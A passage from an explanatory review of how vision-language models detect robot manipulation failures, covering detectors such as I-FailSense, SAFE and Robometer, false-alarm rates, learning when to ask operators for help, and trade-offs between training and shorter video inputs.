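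Grislain and colleagues also tested I-FailSense on physical mistakes, such as missed grasps and slips, in a simulator that wasn't in its training data. It detected 89% of them, compared with 70% for AHA, a larger model trained on this kind of failure. But all 400 attempts in the test were failures, so a detector that rejected every attempt would score 100%. I-FailSense had a 68% false-alarm rate on real robots, which suggests that some of the 89% could come from a tendency to reject unfamiliar video. Adding 400 successful attempts from the new simulator would show whether it does.

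False alarms matter most when a robot usually succeeds. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts and 50 fail. With the rates in the last row of the table, the detector would catch about 40 failures and raise about 289 false alarms, so roughly seven out of eight alerts would be wrong. Even with the much better rates from the simulator, it would catch 43 failures and raise 54 false alarms.

### Reading the policy, and asking for help

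According to Grislain and colleagues, SAFE, another 2025 detector, uses the features in a VLA's final layer, rather than video, to predict control errors such as a failed grasp. It can therefore use information that the policy has computed but not acted on. The progress probes described earlier suggest that such information sometimes exists.

A detector that relies on the policy's features is less independent of the policy. If those features wrongly indicate that the gripper is holding the mug, the detector could make the same mistake. A VLM given video from another camera might detect the empty gripper, although it can also be biased toward predicting success. Combining the two detectors should help most when they fail on different attempts, so researchers would need to measure how often both miss the same failure.

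A robot could also stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, but uncertainty alone may be a poor signal because a model that has hallucinated a grasp can be confident about it. In the 100-attempt test by Liang and colleagues, a detector based on token uncertainty had an average F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for Robometer.

*HELP* instead learns from people when to ask for help. Two operators supervise twelve robots, and one of them presses a key when a robot needs help. A small VLM trains on those moments as positive examples and on normal operation as negative ones, then requests takeovers. The method copies an operator's judgement and doesn't measure the model's own uncertainty. The main robot results give success rates and tasks completed per hour for the whole system, which can't show whether the requests came at the right moments. A direct test would count how many failures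 the requests prevented and how many requests were unnecessary.

### What training and shorter inputs each fix

Removing more frames won't fix a model's preference for the second of two images, because the input is already very short. Training can also teach a model to connect an instruction with the right object, or to recognise a kind of failure it has rarely seen. These improvements tend to be limited to specific errors. For example, the preference training in *ELV-Halluc* reduced confusion between events only when the false details came from the same video. SOUL changes the robot's policy, so it may prevent some failures, but it doesn't make a separate monitor better at reporting them.

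Shortening the input can remove content that training leaves in place, such as a false report in the monitor's own earlier text. It also works with commercial models that users can't retrain. But it may remove an event the model needs later, so REMORA trains a memory to replace the old frames.

The two approaches can also interfere with each other. Robometer takes eight frames at a time as input, always including the first and the current one. In an 80-second attempt, evenly spaced frames would be about 11 seconds apart, so a half-second slip can easily fall between them once it is no longer in the current frame. Training on thousands of slips wouldn't help the model recognise one that is missing from its input.

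These studies don't show how much training helps with long inputs, because the trained models use few images: two for STCR-CoT, eight for Robometer and a handful for I-FailSense. Researchers could test the same VLM before and after training on failures, using both 8 and 240 frames of the same attempts. If the trained model still made more false reports with 240 frames than with 8, it would need a shorter input in addition to the training.
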